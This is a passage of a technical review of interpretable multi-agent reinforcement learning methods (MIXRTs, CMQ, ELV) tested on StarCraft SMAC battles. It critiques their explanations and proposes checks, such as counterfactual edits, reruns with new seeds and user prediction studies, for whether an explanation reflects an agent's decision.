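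1. The first branching point has weights of 2 for health, 5 for distance and −1 for memory, and a bias of −2.5. The total is −1.4, and σ(−1.4) is about 0.20, so 20 per cent of the case goes left and 80 per cent goes right.
2. The left-hand branching point splits its share equally, and the right-hand one sends 90 per cent of its share left. The four leaves receive 0.10, 0.10, 0.72 and 0.08.
3. The leaves hold the numbers −2, 2, 3 and −2. Their average, weighted by the shares, is 2. This is the tree's output and also its memory for the next step.
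4. The tree multiplies its output by a fixed number for each action. If these are 1 for retreating and 0.5 for firing, the values are 2 and 1, and the Stalker retreats.

Liu and colleagues describe the path from root to leaf as the explanation of a decision. In this example, the most important path leads to the third leaf, which alone would give values of 3 and 1.5. The path is a fair approximation here, but it would be a poor one if the shares were more even.

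The multipliers in step 4 are a bigger obstacle. They don't change with the observation, so this tree ranks retreating above firing whenever its output is positive and below it whenever its output is negative. However many actions there are, the tree can produce only one ranking and its reverse. MIXRTs avoids this limit by adding up 32 trees, each with seven branching points and eight leaves. An agent's values then depend on 224 branching points, and the decision comes from the sum of the trees, so no single path describes it. A large weight on the memory also doesn't show which earlier event mattered.

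### What the trees show

A single branching point can still be informative. At one such point in a tree from 3m, the most heavily weighted features were the agent's relation to a particular enemy, whether that enemy was visible, and the agent's own health. High values led towards a leaf that favoured attacking that enemy, and low values led towards leaves that favoured moving west. The leaves also mostly favoured the same target at any given moment, as expected of a team that had learned to concentrate its fire.

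Liu and colleagues also compute each feature's importance by adding up its weights at the lowest branching points, counting each point in proportion to the share of the case that reaches it. But the sign of a weight depends on which leaf is on the left. If we swap the two leaves and reverse the signs of the weights and the bias, every value stays the same, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), but that point's contribution to the importance changes sign. Contributions from different points can therefore add up or cancel for reasons unrelated to the decision. They report that health has negative importance for dead agents, but the minus sign has no fixed meaning. A safer measure would be to change the Stalker's health slightly and recompute its action gap.

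### The size and performance of MIXRTs

The trees need fewer parameters than QMIX, though the comparison with VDN is less flattering.

| Map | QMIX | MIXRTs | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 37,738 | 20,880 | 28,297 |
| 2s3z | 62,892 | 34,448 | 31,883 |
| 3s5z | 111,951 | 48,560 | 35,534 |
| MMM2 | 173,651 | 62,736 | 39,250 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 72,847 | 35,440 | 32,206 |

QMIX's agents use the same kind of network as VDN's. On MMM2, that network accounts for only 39,250 of QMIX's parameters, so most of the 110,915 parameters that MIXRTs saves must come from the mixing network. That reduction is useful, but it doesn't make an individual agent's choice, such as a Marine's, easier to understand.

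Over eight runs per map, MIXRTs won slightly more often than VDN and QMIX on 3m and 8m, came close to QMIX on 2s3z and beat it on 3s5z. It did poorly on a few of the harder maps. Liu and colleagues suggest that its light, linear structure may capture too little in lopsided battles. This is a modest drawback given how simple the trees are.

MIXRTs also replaces the mixing network with trees, which give each agent a positive weight W_i. The joint value is the weighted sum of the individual values. The paper's proof of IGM treats the weights as fixed, but the trees take the individual values as inputs, so the weights can change with them. Suppose two agents have values of 0 and 10 and weights of 0.5 each, for a joint value of 5. If the first agent's value rises to 1 and its weight rises to 0.6, the joint value becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. A higher individual value has lowered the joint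 value, so the design doesn't guarantee IGM.

The weights were nearly equal among the eight Marines on 8m and differed more on 2s3z. At one moment on 2s3z, two fighting Zealots had weights of 0.233 and 0.226, while a third that had fallen behind had 0.163. Liu and colleagues showed 20 people such moments and asked them to rate the credits from 1 (misleading) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). The average ratings were 4.05 for MIXRTs, 3.26 for VDN and 3.00 for QMIX.

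The ratings measure whether the credits look reasonable to an observer, not whether they are accurate. They also don't cover the trees that choose the actions. The researchers left those trees out because the number of features would have overwhelmed non-experts, which is some evidence that the trees are hard to read.

### Concepts in CMQ's mixing network

Decision trees work with the game's features, such as distance and health. A concept bottleneck model puts a layer of broader concepts between the inputs and the output. In the original version, people choose the concepts, the model learns to predict them, and the output depends only on those predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a concept is absent, a person can correct the prediction and see how the output changes.

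CMQ, which Ge and Zhu proposed in 2025, applies this idea to cooperation. For each of 16 concepts, the mixing network uses the state to compute a probability p that the concept is active. It also forms two weighted sums of the agents' individual values, one for when the concept is active and one for when it isn't, and blends them:

concept value = p · (value if active) + (1 − p) · (value if inactive)

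The joint value is a weighted sum of the 16 concept values plus a term that depends on the state.

To edit a concept, a person replaces its probability. In Ge and Zhu's example, the network predicts 0.1, but an expert knows that the concept is active and sets the probability to 1. If the value is 4 when the concept is active and 2 when it isn't, the edit raises the concept value from 2.2 to 4.

The paper says it will show how such edits affect decisions, but it reports no results from any edit. After training, an edit can change only the estimate of how well the team will do, not any agent's action, because CMQ computes the individual values before it uses the concepts. An edit during training could influence the agents, because it would change the errors they learn from.

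It is also unclear what an expert would be correcting. The training loss contains only the TD error, so nothing ties a concept to a human idea, and the paper doesn't name any of the 16 concepts. To get the network used to edits, the procedure makes random corrections during training. This requires the true value of each concept, but the paper doesn't explain where that value would come from. When Ge and Zhu illustrate the method on 2s3z, they pick an active concept at random and show that one agent's contribution was high early on and strongly negative after the agent died. The example may help show how the mixing function behaves, but it doesn't identify what the concept represents.

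Ge and Zhu report that CMQ raised win rates by nearly 20 per cent over leading methods in the hardest SMAC battles and almost always won on corridor, but it wasn't the best method on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Using more concepts improved results slightly on 8m_vs_9m and more clearly on MMM2.

### How ELV computes an individual value

ELV moves the concepts into the agents, where they can affect decisions. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Escaping Local Views*. At each time step, it works as follows:

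1. A recurrent network compresses each agent's history into a memory of 64 numbers.
2. From this memory, the agent fills 16 concept slots. For each slot it computes one list of 16 numbers for "present", another for "absent", and a probability p. The slot's content is c = p · c_present + (1 − p) · c_absent.
3. An encoder compresses all the agents' slots into one context variable z, which has 32 numbers. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the state from z, so the slots have to retain information about the whole battle.
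4. Each slot gets a first-order weight α, which measures how well it matches z, and a second-order weight β, which Sun and colleagues intend to reflect its interactions with teammates' slots. An agent's 16 α add up to 1, and so do its 16 β.
5. The agent adds up its slots, each multiplied by α + β, and a linear function turns the total into action values:

Q_i(a) = w_a · Σ_k (α_k + β_k) c_k + b_a

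The last step is the most useful one for a reader. Because it is linear, the gap between two actions splits exactly into one part per slot:

Q_i(a) − Q_i(b) = (b_a − b_b) + Σ_k (α_k + β_k) (w_a − w_b) · c_k

The Stalker from the first section values retreating at 7.2 and firing at 7.1, a lead of 0.1 for retreating. One slot might add 0.3 to that lead and another subtract 0.2, with the remaining parts at zero. Neither a recurrent network nor the 32 trees in MIXRTs provide such a short explanation of a choice. But Sun and colleagues don't report these parts, and their examples rely on the weights and probabilities.

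The explanation also begins only after the recurrent network, so we can't see what in the Stalker's history filled a slot. The slots hold 256 numbers in total, four times as many as the memory they come from, so they don't force the agent to discard much. A slot can therefore carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem called concept leakage.

### Whether ELV's agents act on their own information

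Under Sun and colleagues' formulas, an ELV agent can't compute its values from its own history alone, although they call their evaluation decentralised. The context variable z depends on every agent's slots, and they confirm that ELV still infers z from these slots at run time. Unless a central computer infers z, each agent has to send its teammates up to 256 numbers at every step.

A Stalker's values can therefore change because of something only a teammate has seen. An explanation based only on the Stalker's own slots would leave out the cause, so anyone who wants to explain a decision later should record z and all the agents' slots.

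It also makes comparisons with VDN and QMIX uneven, since their agents have no such channel. In one foraging experiment with six players and four food items, ELV's final returns stayed about the same whether the agents could see 2, 4 or 8 squares. MA²E, a method in which each agent tries to infer its teammates' information from its own, did much worse at 2 and 4 squares. Sun and colleagues credit the concepts, but receiving teammates' information should make a limited view less harmful whether or not that information takes the form of concepts. A fair control would let QMIX's agents share their memories in the same way.

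### Why the second-order weights contain no interaction

The second-order weights should show which of an agent's concepts matter because of what its teammates are doing. In the published formula, they can't do this directly. ELV scores a pair of slots, c_k from the agent and c_m from a teammate, by placing them end to end and applying a linear function. A linear function of two lists placed end to end is just one function of the first plus another function of the second:

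score(c_k, c_m) = f(c_k) + g(c_m)

ELV adds these scores over all the teammates' slots and turns the totals into weights with softmax, which depends only on differences between totals. Every total contains the same sum of g(c_m), so this sum cancels.

Suppose an agent has two slots with f values of 0.3 and 0.1, and its teammate has two slots with g values of 0.5 and 0.9. The totals are 2 × 0.3 + 1.4 = 2.0 and 2 × 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.6, which give weights of 0.60 and 0.40. Replacing the 1.4 with any other number gives the same weights, so a teammate's slots affect both α and β only through z. Adding a nonlinear step after joining the slots would allow a real interaction between them.

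The same problem affects the paper's measure of how much one agent depends on another, which adds up the scores for every pair of slots and applies softmax across teammates. Here the agent's own part cancels, so the measure ranks the teammates by their own slots and z, whichever agent is supposed to be depending on them. (Graph cooperation modelling, or GCM, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is a different approach to this question. Sun and colleagues comment that such graph methods can reveal who interacts but may not show what the agents exchange.)

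The reported dependencies are also nearly even. At the start of one battle, agent 1 gave its two teammates weights of 0.502 and 0.498. Later, while agent 3 chased an enemy and agent 1 supported it from a distance, the weight on agent 3 rose to 0.541, and the other teammate's was 0.459. The paper calls this a clear asymmetry and concludes that engaging the key target matters more than being nearby. But a change of four percentage points in one battle is weak evidence for that, and by the argument above it shows only that agent 3's slots scored higher than the other teammate's.

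### What ELV's results depend on

Sun and colleagues tested ELV with QMIX's mixing network unchanged, so any improvement had to come from the agents' side or from the extra training terms. Over five runs per task, ELV did better than QMIX on two foraging tasks and on the hardest SMAC maps, most clearly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. It matched the other methods' near-perfect results on six easy maps and did best on SMACv2, especially in teams of ten.

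The paper also combines ELV with VDN. On 6h_vs_8z and corridor, ordinary VDN almost never won, while the combined version often did. The paper attributes VDN's failure to the limits of summing individual values, but the tuned VDN from the section on credit penalties won most of its battles on both maps. The baselines here used default settings, so the experiment shows that ELV is easier to train than an untuned VDN, but it doesn't show that summing caused VDN's failure.

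Part of the improvement comes from an exploration bonus and has little to do with concepts being readable. ELV adds this bonus to the team's reward whenever the agents' next slots are hard to predict. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, ELV got stuck in poor strategies without the bonus, whereas the full version won more than 90 per cent of battles. On corridor, removing the bonus slowed learning and lowered the final win rate. The natural control would be QMIX with a similar bonus.

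The bonus also makes the values harder to interpret, as the diversity bonus in CDS does. Its multiplier starts at 1 and is multiplied by e^(−0.000000092) at each step, so if these are environment steps, it is still 0.63 after five million steps of training. The bonus presumably falls as the predictions improve, but part of an action's value may still reflect how unpredictable its consequences were.

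Another training term requires a decoder to reconstruct each agent's observation from its slots. Removing this term hurt performance most on 6h_vs_8z and made little difference on corridor. Sun and colleagues suggest that the term keeps the concepts stable across diverse unit types, but this seems to fit 6h_vs_8z poorly, since the team there is six Hydralisks, all the same unit type. Removing the second-order weights reduced performance only slightly on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Sun and colleagues argue that these weights matter more in harder tasks, but the weights contain no interaction, so any benefit probably comes from having a second set of attention weights.

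Performance also fell sharply on 3s5z_vs_3s6z with only 8 slots. Increasing the number to 24 helped little on small maps but made results more reliable in complex battles. The trade-off is that 24 slots are much harder to read than 8.

### Naming ELV's concepts and switching them off

ELV is trained without predefined meanings for its slots. After training, Sun and colleagues measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each group of observed features, such as those describing one enemy. They then match each group to a different slot so that the total strength is as high as possible. On 3s_vs_5z, this labeled 11 of the 16 slots.

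The matching must assign every group a slot, even if the link is weak, and the names are rather general. "Enemy unit 3 tracking" could refer to that Zealot's distance, its health or something else about it. The slot for enemy 1 has better support. It became less active as that Zealot moved away from the agent, more active when the Zealot was close again, and abruptly less active when the Zealot died. This comes from one agent in one battle, but it is what the name suggests.

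Editing ELV's slots can change an agent's actions, because the individual values are computed from the slots. In a trained team that won every battle on 3s_vs_5z, the researchers fixed one slot's probability at 0 (absent) or 1 (present) and played ten battles per setting.

| Name given to the slot | Win rate, fixed absent | Win rate, fixed present |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
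| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Enemy 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Previous action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Enemy 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unit type | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With only ten battles per setting, a win rate of 0.9 can't be distinguished from a perfect record. But the drops to 0.00 and 0.10 are far too large to be luck, so the team uses these slots.

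That doesn't mean the names are right. The five enemies are all Zealots, yet the agents lost every battle when the slot for enemy 3 was fixed as absent, and only three in ten when the slot for enemy 5 was. Perhaps enemy 3 starts in a more dangerous place, or perhaps its slot also carries other information. Win rates can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would check whether the agents stop reacting to enemy 3 while still responding normally to the other four. The slots for teammates hardly mattered, possibly because z already supplies the same information.

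### Comparing the agents' decisions

The three methods leave a reader with different things to work with.

| | MIXRTs | CMQ | ELV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable part of the agent's own choice | Branching points in 32 trees | None | A linear sum over 16 slots |
| Who names the parts | The game's designers, who defined the features | Nobody | The researchers, by matching slots to features after training |
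| Performance against QMIX | Similar on easier maps, worse on a few hard ones | Better on most hard maps | Better on hard maps, with shared information and a bonus |
| Effect of an edit on actions | No edits proposed | None after training | Large for some slots |

CMQ helps least in telling two agents' decisions apart, because its concepts describe the team's situation and its agents' own networks stay opaque. In MIXRTs, all agents share one set of trees, which take an agent label as an input. Liu and colleagues point out that adding up the weights along the chosen path gives explanations that don't distinguish the agents, because all agents use the same weights. However, the shares at each branching point differ between agents. Giving two agents the same history and changing only the label, as in the earlier procedure for comparing values, would show which branching points treat them differently.

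ELV's slots come closer to having a shared meaning across agents. When Sun and colleagues plotted the contents of the slots, the points formed separate clusters, each containing points from different agents. If a slot does mean roughly the same thing for every agent, a reader can compare two agents slot by slot. For example, two Stalkers might both prefer retreating by 0.1, one mainly because of the slot for its own state and the other mainly because of the slot for enemy 3. Their action gaps would be identical, so a similarity score computed on the values alone could not detect the difference.

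## Checking that a readable value explains the decision

A reviewer might conclude from ELV's slots that a Stalker retreated because of enemy 3, or from the feature importance in MIXRTs that it retreated because its health was low. The reviewer can test such explanations. For example, if low health was the reason, the Stalker should be less inclined to retreat at full health. The table lists four checks, starting with the one that takes the least work.

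| Check | What failure looks like | Did the papers on NA²Q, MIXRTs and CMQ run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input or concept that the explanation names | The agent's preferences barely move | MIXRTs only, using win rates |
| Replace one action and measure the return | The return changes by a very different amount from the one stated | None in their main experiments |
| Retrain with new seeds | The same decision gets a different explanation | NA²Q only, for its plotted functions |
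| Ask people to predict the next action | They do no better than people without the explanation | None, though MIXRTs had people rate its credits |

### Changing what the explanation names

The first check needs only the agent's network and some saved moments of play:

1. Save the agent's observation and memory at the moment of the decision.
2. Change only the named feature, to a value that occurs in real play. For example, raise the Stalker's health from 0.3 to 0.9.
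3. Recompute the action values, and record both the top-ranked action and the gap between retreating and firing.
4. Make a comparable change to a feature that the explanation treats as unimportant.

The explanation fails if changing the named feature moves the gap no more than changing the unimportant one does. The gap is a better measure than the action because a lead of 5 for retreating could shrink to 1 without changing the action. If the gap hardly moves, it is worth also replaying the previous few steps with the changed health, since the agent's memory may already contain the old value.

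Liu and colleagues ran a version of this check on MIXRTs. At every step they ranked the features by importance, set some of them to zero and reran the trees to select actions. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Map | Nothing masked | Least important 10% masked | Most important 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 100 | 97 | 64 |
| 2s3z | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 63 | 42 | 0 |

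The ranking carries some information, but on 5m_vs_6m, masking the features ranked least important reduced the team's wins by a third. This may be because the sign of a feature's importance has no fixed meaning in MIXRTs. If the ranking used signed scores, features with large negative scores would have counted as unimportant.

Zero is also a poor neutral value in SMAC because a row of zeros means that a unit is dead or out of sight, so masking can make an enemy seem to vanish. As in the experiment that edited ELV's slots, a drop in win rate shows that the team needs the masked features, but it doesn't show that the explanation of a particular retreat is right.

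### Concept leakage

An edit to a concept can change the action even if the concept's name is misleading. Suppose a slot has the name "enemy near", and the Stalker's value for retreating exceeds its value for firing by 20p − 17, where p is the probability that the concept is present. An enemy is equally near in two moments:

| Stalker's health | p | Lead for retreating | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
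| Low | 0.9 | 1 | Retreat |
| Full | 0.8 | −1 | Fire |

A reader would see "enemy near" strongly active in both moments and blame the enemy for the retreat, although only the Stalker's health differed. This is an example of concept leakage. Setting p to 0 in the first moment would make the Stalker fire, so a reviewer who only edited the concept would wrongly conclude that its name was right.

To find the leak, the reviewer can change the enemy's distance and the Stalker's health separately and see which one changes p. The reviewer can also round p to 0 or 1. In the example, p would then be 1 at both moments, and the Stalker would retreat both times. Rounding changes its decision at the second moment, which shows that the original decision depended on more than whether the concept was present.

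Rounding isn't enough for ELV or CMQ, because their concepts contain more than a probability p. The 16 numbers in an ELV slot depend on the agent's memory, so they can vary while p stays at 1. In CMQ, the weights behind each concept's value depend on the whole state.

Ge and Zhu cite a paper on leakage but don't report a test for it. They plot the contents of three CMQ concepts in two dimensions and interpret the clear clusters as distinct ways of cooperating. But CMQ uses separate layers for each concept, and for its active and inactive versions, so the points could form clusters even if the concepts had no useful meaning.

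### Why attention weights and heat maps can mislead

A heat map may show something that does not affect the decision. NA²Q's masks are an example, since removing the network that generates them would leave a trained agent's actions unchanged.

In foraging, the masks highlighted food within the agent's sight, and Liu and colleagues note that people also look selectively at parts of a scene. The heat map is therefore plausible, but a person who knows the game would highlight the same food without knowing anything about the agent. A better test would be to remove the highlighted food from the agent's observation and recompute the agent's values.

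Attention weights that do affect the decision, like those in ELV, can also mislead, because a slot's effect depends on its content as well as its weight. Suppose one slot has a weight of 0.7 and its content favours retreating by 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.3 and its content favours retreating by 2. The first adds 0.07 to the lead for retreating and the second adds 0.6, so the second has more than eight times the effect despite its lower weight. If two slots have identical contents, any division of a fixed total weight between them gives the same decision. Reporting each slot's contribution to the action gap is therefore safer than reporting its weight alone.

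### Replacing an action and measuring the return

The second check compares what an explanation says an action was worth with what happens when the agent does something else:

1. Save the full state of the simulator and every agent's memory.
2. Run the game from that point with the agent's actual action, then with a stated alternative, keeping the teammates' actions at that step the same.
3. Let all the agents follow their own networks until the end.
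4. Repeat both versions with many random seeds, and subtract the average discounted returns.
5. Compare the result with the action gap in VDN, or with the change in the joint value in QMIX, where an agent's own gaps have no fixed scale.

Small gaps take many runs to check. If the return has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, a difference of 1 point between two actions needs about 32 runs of each to reach two standard errors. A difference of 0.1, like the Stalker's slight preference for retreating, needs about 3,200.

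A mismatch at one moment doesn't prove the value wrong, because a VDN gap averages over teammates' actions and over situations the agent can't tell apart. The reviewer should therefore group many moments with similar gaps. If the gaps in a group are all about 1 but replacing the action doesn't lower the team's return on average, the gaps don't measure what the actions were worth.

The NA²Q paper shows a moment that would have suited this check. In a battle on 3s_vs_5z, agent 3 took a random exploratory action and moved away from its teammates. Its contribution was lower than theirs, which the paper interprets as agent 3 not helping the team. But in NA²Q, no action can give an agent's own term a higher value than its top-ranked action does, so the low contribution may reflect only the low value the network assigned to the action. Restoring the battle to that moment and giving agent 3 its top-ranked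 action instead would have shown how moving away affected the result.

### Attribution methods for trained teams

Methods that measure each agent's effect after training have to choose what replaces its action. For Agent Importance, Mahjoub and colleagues use a no-op, an action that does nothing. They cite a study by Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez that compared a no-op, a random action and a teammate's action as substitutes for removing an agent. The no-op came closest to the true Shapley value. In SMAC, however, only dead units can take the no-op, so a reviewer would have to use "stop" for living ones. An idle agent may still block its teammates' way.

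Agent Importance did well in a foraging game where the right answer was fairly clear. The three agents always had levels 1, 2 and 3, and it ranked them in that order for VDN and QMIX. Computing the Shapley value took about two hours for a single step with 20 agents. Agent Importance avoids that delay, but its copies of the environment used up to 200 gigabytes of memory in tests of larger teams.

*MACIE* (2025) compares agents with a random baseline. In its predator–prey task, one agent scored −8.333, meaning random actions would have worked better, and the other scored 3.333. The paper converts these scores into shares of 71.4 and 28.6 per cent, which omit the minus sign. Someone who saw only the shares would think the harmful agent had contributed more.

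The choice of replacement can greatly change how important each agent appears. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly importance was spread across agents in teams of language models, on a scale where 1 means equal importance. In teams with a central coordinator, removing agents gave a score of 0.58, while replacing their underlying model gave 0.93. An agent can therefore be indispensable even if its model is easy to replace.

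Lu and colleagues also used a language model to predict what would happen without an agent. On a planning task, its predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the team failed. Such predictions are therefore a poor substitute for replacing the agent and running the task.

Restoring the same situation may be impossible outside a simulator. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) suggests using knowledge of similar agents instead. In its example, an agent picks up a red pill when the left door is open, which makes it 99.6 per cent likely to be the kind that prefers red. A model of such agents can then predict what this agent would have done with the other door open. According to the paper, such predictions are not meaningful without a suitable group of similar agents.

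### Intended Cooperation Values

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that needs neither rewards nor value functions. Intended Cooperation Values (ICVs) measure how one agent's action changes its teammates' policies, the probabilities with which they choose their actions. The calculation for certainty works as follows:

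1. Take a time step at which all the agents have chosen their actions, and put the agents in a random order.
2. Update each agent's part of the state in that order, leaving the other parts as they were.
3. Before and after agent i's update, compute the action probabilities of the teammates that come later in the order.
4. Credit agent i with the total fall in their entropy, which is lower when they are more certain.
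5. Average the result over many time steps.

Suppose a teammate is equally likely to go left or down, so the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. Agent 1 then opens a gate on the left, and the teammate's probability of going left rises to 90 per cent. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so agent 1 gets a credit of 0.53.

A second version measures whether agent i's action makes the agents' preferences more alike. It puts both agents in the same position and checks whether agent i's action has brought their action probabilities closer together.

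Selmonaj and colleagues compared ICVs with the estimates of critics, networks trained to predict the return. Over 500 episodes of a foraging game in which all the agents must surround and load the same apple together, agents that made their teammates more certain also tended to raise the predicted return. In a game of tag, however, approaching predators made the prey more certain to flee but lowered the prey's predicted return. A positive ICV can therefore mean help or harm. In simulated football, the two measures matched only loosely. Critics can also be wrong, so comparing ICVs with measured returns would be a stronger test.

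The number of possible orders grows quickly with team size, so in practice the method samples one order per step. Reconstructing the intermediate states also takes a lot of processing in complex games. If agents can't see the whole state, ICVs may miss some effects.

ICVs measure something different from individual values. If one Stalker's retreat draws the Zealots away and makes its teammates more certain to fire, an ICV could detect that effect, while the Stalker's action gap would combine it with every other consequence of retreating.

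The method doesn't transfer directly to VDN or QMIX, because their trained agents always take the top-ranked action and so have an entropy of zero. A reviewer could turn the individual values into probabilities with the softmax function, but the entropy would then depend on the scale of the values. With two actions, a gap of 1 between their values gives an entropy of 0.84 bits, and a gap of 3 gives 0.28. Since QMIX can triple an agent's values without changing any decision, its ICVs would be partly arbitrary. VDN fixes the scale of the gaps, but the reviewer would still have to choose how strongly the softmax favours the top action.

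### Retraining with new seeds

For the third check, the reviewer trains several teams that differ only in their random seeds, gives them the same saved histories and compares the explanations wherever the teams choose the same action. The reviewer needs to match the concept slots across teams before comparing, because slot 5 in one team may represent the same concept as slot 9 in another.

If one team retreats because of low health and another because an enemy is close, both explanations may be right, since different networks can reach the same decision in different ways. But the reviewer can no longer claim that Stalkers trained this way generally retreat because of low health.

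The ten NA²Q models described earlier had similar plotted functions, which is good evidence that those functions are stable, but not that the masks are. For MIXRTs, Liu and colleagues examined the importance of health over 32 battles. This shows how the explanation varies between battles, but not whether another training run would produce the same one. They had already trained eight teams per map to measure performance, so they could have compared explanations across seeds without further training. Ge and Zhu don't compare CMQ's concepts across seeds either.

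### Asking people to predict the next action

People may find an explanation convincing without being able to use it, so a user study should test their predictions as well as ask for their opinions. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) ran two such studies in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their explanations describe which agents do which tasks and in what order, rather than individual values, and their agents didn't use value decomposition.

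In the first study, 20 people answered questions about a team's plans using either the new summaries or separate flowcharts for each agent. They got an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions right with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Their ratings reflected little of this improvement, with the summaries scoring significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

In the second study, 21 people predicted what search-and-rescue agents would do. For some questions, they saw a map where the agents had failed to do a task, with an explanation of why, and then made a prediction about a second map. The new explanations improved accuracy on all three types of question, and this time all seven ratings rose too.

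In a similar study of VDN or QMIX, people should see explanations of earlier moments and then predict the action in a new one. They shouldn't see the individual values for the new moment, because the highest value gives away the answer. One control group should see the same battles without explanations, since many moves are obvious to anyone who knows the game. Another should see explanations taken from unrelated moments. If that group predicts as well as the people who see the real explanations, the content of the explanations isn't helping.
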